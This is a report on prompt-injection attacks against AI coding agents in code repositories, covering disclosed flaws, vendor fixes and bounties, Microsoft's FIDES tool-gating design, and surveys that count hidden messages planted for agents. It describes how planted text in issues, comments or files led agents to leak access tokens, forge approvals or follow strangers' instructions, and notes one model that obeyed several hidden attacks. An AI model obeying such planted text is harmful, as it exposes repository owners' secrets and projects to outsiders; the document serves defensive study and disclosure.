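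In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that review changes or carry out routine tasks in code repositories. Text in an issue, comment or pull request could trick an agent into revealing the access keys it held. Cline's issue-sorting bot was exposed to the same danger.

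SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them.

| Agent | Code | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Public | $100 | Blocked one tool and expanded its security documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Public | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
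| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Closed | $500 | Called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* covers the earlier history, and names Microsoft because it owns GitHub. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid in November. GitHub first dismissed its report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid in March. The Next Web describes the amount of Google's bounty as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reports it.

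Anthropic paid only $100 for a flaw it had rated critical. LangChain's reporters had received $125 for an accepted flaw on huntr, and curl, a much smaller project, had offered at least $500 before it closed its programme. A payment of $100 could not fund much research, so the quality of the companies' responses mattered more than their bounties.

Guan considers the fixes partial. Google changed what the model reads but left its tools as they were, so a better-worded attack could have the same effect. Anthropic removed one tool that the attack had used instead of allowing only the few tools a security reviewer needs. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the criticism is of its design and does not prove that it fails. The criticism is fair, because an agent that reviews code has little need for broad command-line access.

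Some projects were safer than the headlines implied. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that by default GitHub withholds a repository's secrets when someone proposes a change from their own copy of the code. But most AI agents need those secrets to work, so their users choose a setting that makes the secrets available. Copilot Agent had a further safeguard because a developer had to assign the hostile issue to it, though that would not help much if the developer could not see the planted text.

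Attackers had also begun trying such methods outside researchers' tests. Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in several public repositories. In one, a stranger got an agent to propose a harmful change to a copy of a large documentation project. Microsoft suspects the stranger was practicing on the copy. A maintainer would also have had to accept the change. The case still goes further than the demonstrations Brennan of OpenHands knew of in August 2025.

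### Did the companies really publish nothing?

The Next Web's most serious charge is that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. This seems to be correct for Guan's reports, but Google has published an advisory for one of its agents. On 24 April 2026 it released one for Gemini CLI and its GitHub action, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), with the maximum severity score of 10. It concerns ways to bypass the agent's trust settings and its list of permitted tools.

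A CVE for the same two products followed on 24 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes a failure that let an attacker run commands before the sandbox started. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham, not Guan's group. Google therefore published when a check in its own software failed, but apparently did not when planted text misled the model and the company responded by rewording the prompt.

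The difference matters because many users pin an agent to one version on GitHub. Anthropic blocked the tool, but that doesn't protect a project that stays on the old version, and without an advisory, its maintainers won't get a warning from any scanner. Anthropic also updated its documentation, but people seldom reread the documentation for software that already works.

Theia's three CVEs show that the existing system can handle flaws in AI agents, including those in which the injection itself is the flaw, contrary to The Next Web's explanation that the industry has no established way to disclose them. A more likely obstacle is that an advisory normally names a version that is safe to install, and none of the three companies could honestly promise one. GitHub's own guidance allows for advisories without a safe version, so even after calling the Copilot Agent problem a design limitation, GitHub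 could have published an advisory with precautions.

Anthropic handled a later report about a related agent much faster. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft told Anthropic that Claude Code Action, which runs Claude inside a repository, protected secrets from the agent's command tool but not from its file-reading tool. Six days later, Anthropic released a mitigation that stopped the file-reading tool from opening certain sensitive files. As with Guan's report, Anthropic blocked the method the researchers had used but left the agent's broader access in place.

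Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model examine the running agent for an hour, but the model found nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave the model the action's public code and the obfuscated software underlying it, and directed its work themselves. Open code helps people find flaws, but keeping part of the product closed did not stop the researchers from finding this one.

Microsoft advises maintainers to follow a "Rule of Two", under which an agent that runs automatically in a repository should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because it also covers damage to files. Microsoft also recommends giving each automated process its own key with the fewest permissions possible, and setting up alerts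 for unusual use. Unlike a better prompt, these measures limit the damage when the model is misled.

Microsoft also points readers to the design of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a newer system for running agents in repositories. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw in that system that let a stranger obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones.

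### FIDES: checking labels before a tool runs

Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building agents, gained an experimental feature called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers attach two labels to the information an agent receives. One label marks the information as trusted or untrusted, and the other marks how secret it is (public, private, or tied to someone's identity).

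FIDES tracks everything the model reads during a task and applies the most cautious label of each kind to the whole task. If the agent reads ten trusted documents and one untrusted email, the task is labeled untrusted. Each sensitive tool has a rule about which labels it accepts. Ordinary software checks that rule before the tool runs, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

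Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts new issues for a project. It can read issues, open and change files, and post public comments. A stranger submits what looks like an ordinary bug report but includes a request to publish a private file.

| What the agent tries to do | Labels on the task at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's issue | Trusted, public | Allowed; the task becomes untrusted |
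| Open the private file | Untrusted, public | Allowed; the task also becomes private |
| Post the file's contents in a comment | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public information |
| Change a project file instead | Untrusted, public or private | Blocked, because this tool refuses untrusted input |

FIDES works even if the model does not detect the attack. In the example, the model follows the stranger's instructions and opens the file, but FIDES stops it from sending the contents out. The developer can also set FIDES to request a person's approval instead of refusing outright. The request includes the name of the tool and the label that caused the block.

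Microsoft describes the comment rule in two ways. It first says that FIDES refuses to post any comment while untrusted text is in use, but in the detailed example, FIDES blocks the comment only because the task has become private. Under the second version, a stranger might still get the agent to post a false or insulting comment that contains no secrets. A developer who wants to prevent this should make the comment tool also refuse untrusted input.

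The rules also restrict the agent's legitimate work. Microsoft gives it access to files so that it can quote relevant code and correct obvious typos. But under the example's labels, opening any file makes the task private, so the agent needs approval to quote even a harmless line in a comment. It also needs approval to correct an error that a stranger has reported, because the report is untrusted. A developer could solve the first problem by labeling public code as public. The second is harder to solve because the rule is meant to stop the agent from changing the project at a stranger's request. Frequent approval requests could also cause the fatigue that makes OpenCode's maintainers doubt the value of approval prompts.

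FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model by default. A second model with no tools summarizes the text, and FIDES labels the summary untrusted too. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a similar arrangement, but users have to set it up themselves. Hiding the text prevents it from misleading the main model directly, but the second model adds cost and may leave out something important.

Microsoft acknowledges two weaknesses. A source that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so one oversight can leave the agent unprotected. Also, once untrusted text enters a task, it restricts everything the agent does afterwards unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. They should, because a developer who forgets a label would then see a blocked action and could correct the mistake.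 Under the current default, the developer might not notice the mistake until something is stolen.

FIDES would not stop an image leak by itself either. It checks tools before they run, but in OpenHands, Theia and Codex the leak happened when the chat window displayed the model's reply, which requires no tool. A project that adopts FIDES would still have to block remote images.

### What staff and money changed

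The clearest benefit of a security team is that somebody reads the reports. OpenHands and Cline left researchers without a useful reply for months, while Anthropic was asking Guan technical questions within weeks. But a project doesn't need a large company's resources to respond quickly, since OpenClaw and later Cline also did so. A small project mainly needs a named person to check private reports and someone to cover when that person is away.

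The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys details of software flaws and reports them to vendors, sent OpenAI a report about Codex on 24 February. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, reproduced the reported behaviour by 6 April, and a week later rejected the report as out of scope for its bounty programme. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not want a bounty and asked when the flaw would be fixed. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default version of Codex. The Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on 28 April, 63 days after the report.

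The flaw may not have involved prompt injection, but the exchange shows a risk of running security reports through a bounty programme, where a project can confuse whether a flaw deserves a payment with whether users need a fix. The limits of OpenAI's bounty programme were not a good reason to leave this flaw unfixed, though OpenAI may have had another reason that was. LangChain's rules created a similar problem when they excluded the experimental package from payment and then from consideration.

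The Eclipse Foundation has staff who know how to assign and publish CVEs for many projects. Small projects could copy this arrangement more easily than a bounty budget. GitHub already assigns CVEs to open-source projects that request them, so cost is not the main barrier to publishing. Maintainers also have to decide that users should know about the flaw, and three large companies apparently decided that users did not need to know about Guan's findings.

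Large companies can also pay for research that others reuse. Microsoft's FIDES is in an open-source toolkit, so a volunteer project can study or adopt it without funding the research itself. The project would still need to do considerable work to label every source and choose a rule for each tool.

The company cases also weaken maintainers' frequent argument that they cannot fix prompt injection because they did not train the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their own models, and planted text still misled their agents. Their most reliable fixes were changes to ordinary software, such as when OpenAI stopped loading images and Google made its agent ask about every command. OpenHands and Cline could have stopped loading images in 2025 without training a model.

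## What surveys of many projects show

The failures at OpenHands and Cline became known because researchers gave up waiting and published. Suppose a researcher privately reports the same flaw to ten projects. Seven fix it within a week and mention only "bug fixes" in their release notes, and three never reply. The researcher writes about those three, and readers conclude that projects ignore security reports, although most of the ten handled theirs well.

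Surveys of many projects only partly correct this, because most start from published vulnerabilities and so tend to leave out reports that projects rejected or never answered. For example, Rehberger documented an image-based data leak in OpenHands in detail, but a survey of advisories would miss it because it has no listed advisory.

### What the vulnerability databases contain

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects for building, running or connecting language models. Two authors independently labelled the cause of each vulnerability, and a third helped settle disagreements. The two disagreed fairly often in a trial round, but their labels nearly always matched after they clarified the definitions.

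Twelve of the projects were agent frameworks, including LangChain. They accounted for 41 of the vulnerabilities, or 3.4 per project, compared with 10 per project for chat applications and other user interfaces. This doesn't show that agent frameworks are safer, because about two-thirds of the sample (348 of 529) came from huntr, the bounty platform that LangChain once used, and the counts partly reflect where bounty hunters chose to look. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the counts also miss undisclosed flaws.

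The study gives causes for the whole sample but not for the agent frameworks separately. More than 80% of the flaws were of kinds that affect any software. The most common was path traversal, which lets an attacker make a program open files outside the intended folder. Only 24 flaws, or 4.5%, involved prompt injection. In each of these, the software used the model's output without checking it properly, for example by running it as code or as a database query. Each therefore involved a fault in the program itself that maintainers could correct, and LangChain and OpenClaw now ask reporters to show such a fault.

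Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test. They counted a flaw only if an attacker had to go through a language model to exploit it. They took 230 software components from huntr's list and found 2,888 vulnerabilities in them in three public databases. Five security researchers labelled each vulnerability independently and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 116 to be relevant to language-model systems, of which 41 passed the test. The other 75 were in the same kind of software, but an attacker could exploit them without a model. (The 41 are not the same flaws as the 41 that Wang and colleagues found in agent frameworks.)

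| How the model's output caused harm | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The software ran code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 |
| The software ran a database query that the model wrote | 7 |
| The model chose a harmful tool or gave a tool harmful inputs | 7 |
| The software displayed the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| The software made a mistake when interpreting the model's output | 3 |

Two-thirds of these flaws resemble LangChain's early problems, and Ma and colleagues cite LLMMathChain as an example. Only seven involve an agent's choice of tools, the danger that most concerns users of OpenHands or OpenClaw. The sample ends in 2025, before OpenClaw became famous and Eclipse Theia had its three CVEs. It also omits coding-agent flaws that were never recorded in a database.

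About half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) were rated critical, a larger share than in the other groups Ma and colleagues examined. The paper's abstract and main text give different figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. The mix of flaws probably explains much of the difference, since a flaw that lets a stranger run code usually gets a high score whether or not a model is involved.

Prompt injection is a small part of the published record by every count. The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues started with. They also cite another dataset, LLMSCBench, in which an attacker needed a model for 11 of 1,229 flaws, or 0.9%. Like OpenClaw's 2.3%, these figures leave out rejected reports, so they don't measure prompt injection's share of the danger to users. The two surveys also aren't independent, because both relied heavily on huntr.

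### Whether the fixes worked

The surveys contain less evidence about fixes. According to Ma and colleagues, the dataset that Wang and colleagues assembled contains 300 patches for 529 vulnerabilities. Maintainers may have fixed many of the other vulnerabilities in changes that the researchers could not identify, as probably happened with some of OpenClaw's advisories.

A fix also protects only the people who install it. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, so the figure is weak evidence about coding agents on people's laptops. But it shows that many operators keep running vulnerable software after a flaw is public.

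Ma and colleagues also tested how well AI tools could repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of tool and model. Sixteen of the 20 repaired no flaws in at least one of three categories: database queries, tool choices and displayed output. In the analysis of failures, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed tests for either stopping the attack or keeping the software working, but not both. These results are for AI tools, not maintainers, though LangChain's maintainers had the same difficulty with PALChain.

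A mid-2026 survey of eleven open-source agents found that ten had inadequate filters for dangerous commands.

### Hidden messages to AI agents

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware did not rely on reported flaws. They searched GitHub for text that is hidden on the displayed page but that an agent receives when it reads the underlying file. Such text can be placed in comments that GitHub never displays, which projects often use for harmless notes to contributors.

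Nakibly and Babo scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026. Two language models narrowed the hidden text to 13,141 items. The researchers then removed 7,890 items whose hidden text GitHub had copied from a project's own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They confirmed 2,281 messages to AI agents, or about 16 per million items scanned.

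| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Share | Who usually wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | Owners, members and project leads |
| Steering what someone's AI writes | 374 | 16% | Project members and contributors |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 | 15% | Projects, mostly through their templates |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | Mostly outsiders |

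OpenHands is among the projects that use hidden text defensively. Its pull request template asks AI agents to leave one section for a person to complete, so that a human vouches for the testing.

The attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorted new issues. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output settings, and so had evidently studied the project's files first. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories owned by six large companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

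In 19 of the 43 cases, the most common kind, the attacker tried to steal passwords or tokens. In another 16, the attacker tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker's benefit. Eleven of those came from one account, which asked agents to star its repositories and follow it. In the remaining eight, the attacker tried to forge an agent's decision, such as its approval of an issue. Some of the 43 may have been tests by bug hunters, since six sent data to services that security researchers often use. Nakibly and Babo still counted them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets.

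Automated counts of such attacks can be badly wrong. The stronger of the two models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items the model had put in another category. A keyword search also produced mostly false alarms (116 of 123 matches), including many from people discussing prompt injection.

The figure of 43 is also a minimum, because the researchers counted only hidden text. The attack on Cline's issue bot used an issue's title, which everyone can see, so it would not have been counted.

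Nakibly and Babo also checked what had happened to the attacks by 10 November 2026. Thirty-four were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Eight had disappeared, seven of them because the account that was collecting stars had deleted its own repositories. Microsoft's Wassette was the only targeted project that removed the attack.

This is a poor record, but the maintainers were not necessarily careless. Some may not have noticed text that GitHub doesn't display, and others may have known that their agent could not act on it. However, an agent can still read a closed issue, so maintainers who find such text should delete it.

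Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four models followed none of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight, but none after the researchers removed the hidden comments. They ran each attack only once per model, and a real project's setup might be safer or less safe. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using a small, cheap model for a bot that reads every new issue.

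### How many repositories run such bots

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many repositories might be exposed. A search of GitHub for the paper in September 2026 found about 30,300 automation files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

These figures measure how widely the bots are used rather than how dangerous they are. A bot that runs only when a maintainer asks for it is much safer than one that responds to anyone, as Cline's did, and the search doesn't show how many there are of each kind. One repository may also contain several of the files.

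Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks on such bots in their own repositories and disclosed the flaws they confirmed to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They released their test attacks after the agreed disclosure period ended, and they warn that the companies may have changed their products since the tests. They did not send new reports about two attacks that resembled ones already public. This saves the companies some work but assumes they had recognised the earlier reports as relevant to their own products.

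### Security changes written by AI agents

Two surveys examine what happens when an AI agent submits a security change as a pull request. They cover popular repositories of all kinds and do not measure how agent projects review reports of prompt injection. But they show how maintainers treat security work from AI when it includes code, which OpenCode's ban on AI-written reports doesn't address.

Both surveys use the same collection of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, from repositories with at least 100 stars. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the collection for security terms, checked the 2,598 matches by hand and kept 1,293. They compared these with the agents' other pull requests and with people's work in some of the same repositories.

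| Author and subject | Share merged, of those closed | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent, security | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| AI agent, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours (about 7 minutes) |
| Person, security | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| Person, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Maintainers merged the agents' security changes less often than their other work, but much of the difference comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues used description length as a rough measure of size. Maintainers merged about 85% of pull requests with short or medium descriptions, whether or not they concerned security. Among those with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others. Three-quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, which lowered their overall merge rate.

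The mix of agents also affects the gap in acceptance rates between security changes and other changes. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the whole collection but a much smaller part of the security work, and maintainers accepted most of its changes within minutes. The overall gap is 15.8 percentage points, larger than for any single agent. The gap is 15.0 points for Claude Code, 5.9 for GitHub's Copilot and 3.7 for Devin, while maintainers accepted security changes from Codex and Cursor slightly more often than their other changes.

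The gap between agents and people is harder to explain because Siddiq and colleagues did not adjust that comparison for the size of the changes. Maintainers may trust people more, or the agents may have attempted larger changes.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used different search terms from Siddiq and colleagues and had a Google model check the matches. It found 675 pull requests, about half as many as Siddiq's team found in the same collection, so the two teams disagreed about what counts as security work. Rabbi and colleagues report that maintainers had merged 52.4% and closed 32.4% without merging, while 15.1% were still open. Leaving out the open ones gives a merge rate of 61.8%, almost the same as in the other survey. The similar rates are reassuring about the calculation, but they aren't independent confirmation because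 both surveys drew on the same collection.

Two of the authors also read the discussion of all 219 rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers had turned them down.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| No recent activity | 12.3% |
| New bugs or incompatibility with existing software | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| Little or no benefit | 5.5% |
| Missing or failing tests | 4.1% |
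| Explicit distrust of AI-written code | 1.8% |
| Other or unclear | 21.1% |

Outright objections to AI authorship were rare, although they may have caused some of the unexplained rejections. More than half of the pull requests ended with no explanation or because of inactivity, so the person running the agent didn't learn whether the change was correct. Security changes still got more feedback than agents' pull requests in general. Rabbi and colleagues cite research by Watanabe and colleagues in which 63.7% of rejections across all types of agent pull requests had no explanation.

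They also ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for likely security flaws, on the code before and after each change. It flagged new problems in 104 of the 675 pull requests. By their figures, it flagged about 14% of the merged changes and 13% of the rejected ones, so maintainers' decisions had almost no connection with the scanner's results. Some of the alerts were surely false, but maintainers could run a scanner like this before reviewing a change and then decide which alerts matter.

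Both surveys cover pull requests made before autumn 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, as curl's maintainers found with AI-written security reports, so the acceptance rates may be out of date. The unexplained rejections are less likely to have stopped, because they depend on how much time maintainers have.

### What no survey has measured

No survey has measured the share of prompt injection reports that projects reject. The totals from LangChain and OpenClaw cover every kind of flaw. The two projects also attract different reporters and apply different rules, so even their overall rejection rates are hard to compare.

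There is no figure across projects for how long a private injection report waits for its first useful reply, so nobody knows whether the long waits at OpenHands and Cline were typical. No survey has retested a large number of injection fixes to see how many fail when an attacker rewords the text or uses another route.

Wang and colleagues have collected 1,497 public reports from the bounty platform huntr, along with discussions between reporters and maintainers. Researchers could start by picking out the reports about prompt injection and comparing the reasons for each decision. But the results would apply only to projects on a bounty platform, where people have a financial reason to submit weak reports.

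A better study would record reports before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could announce each report soon after sending it, as Google Project Zero does. They would then have to follow up on every report, including those that a project fixed quietly or rejected with a good explanation.
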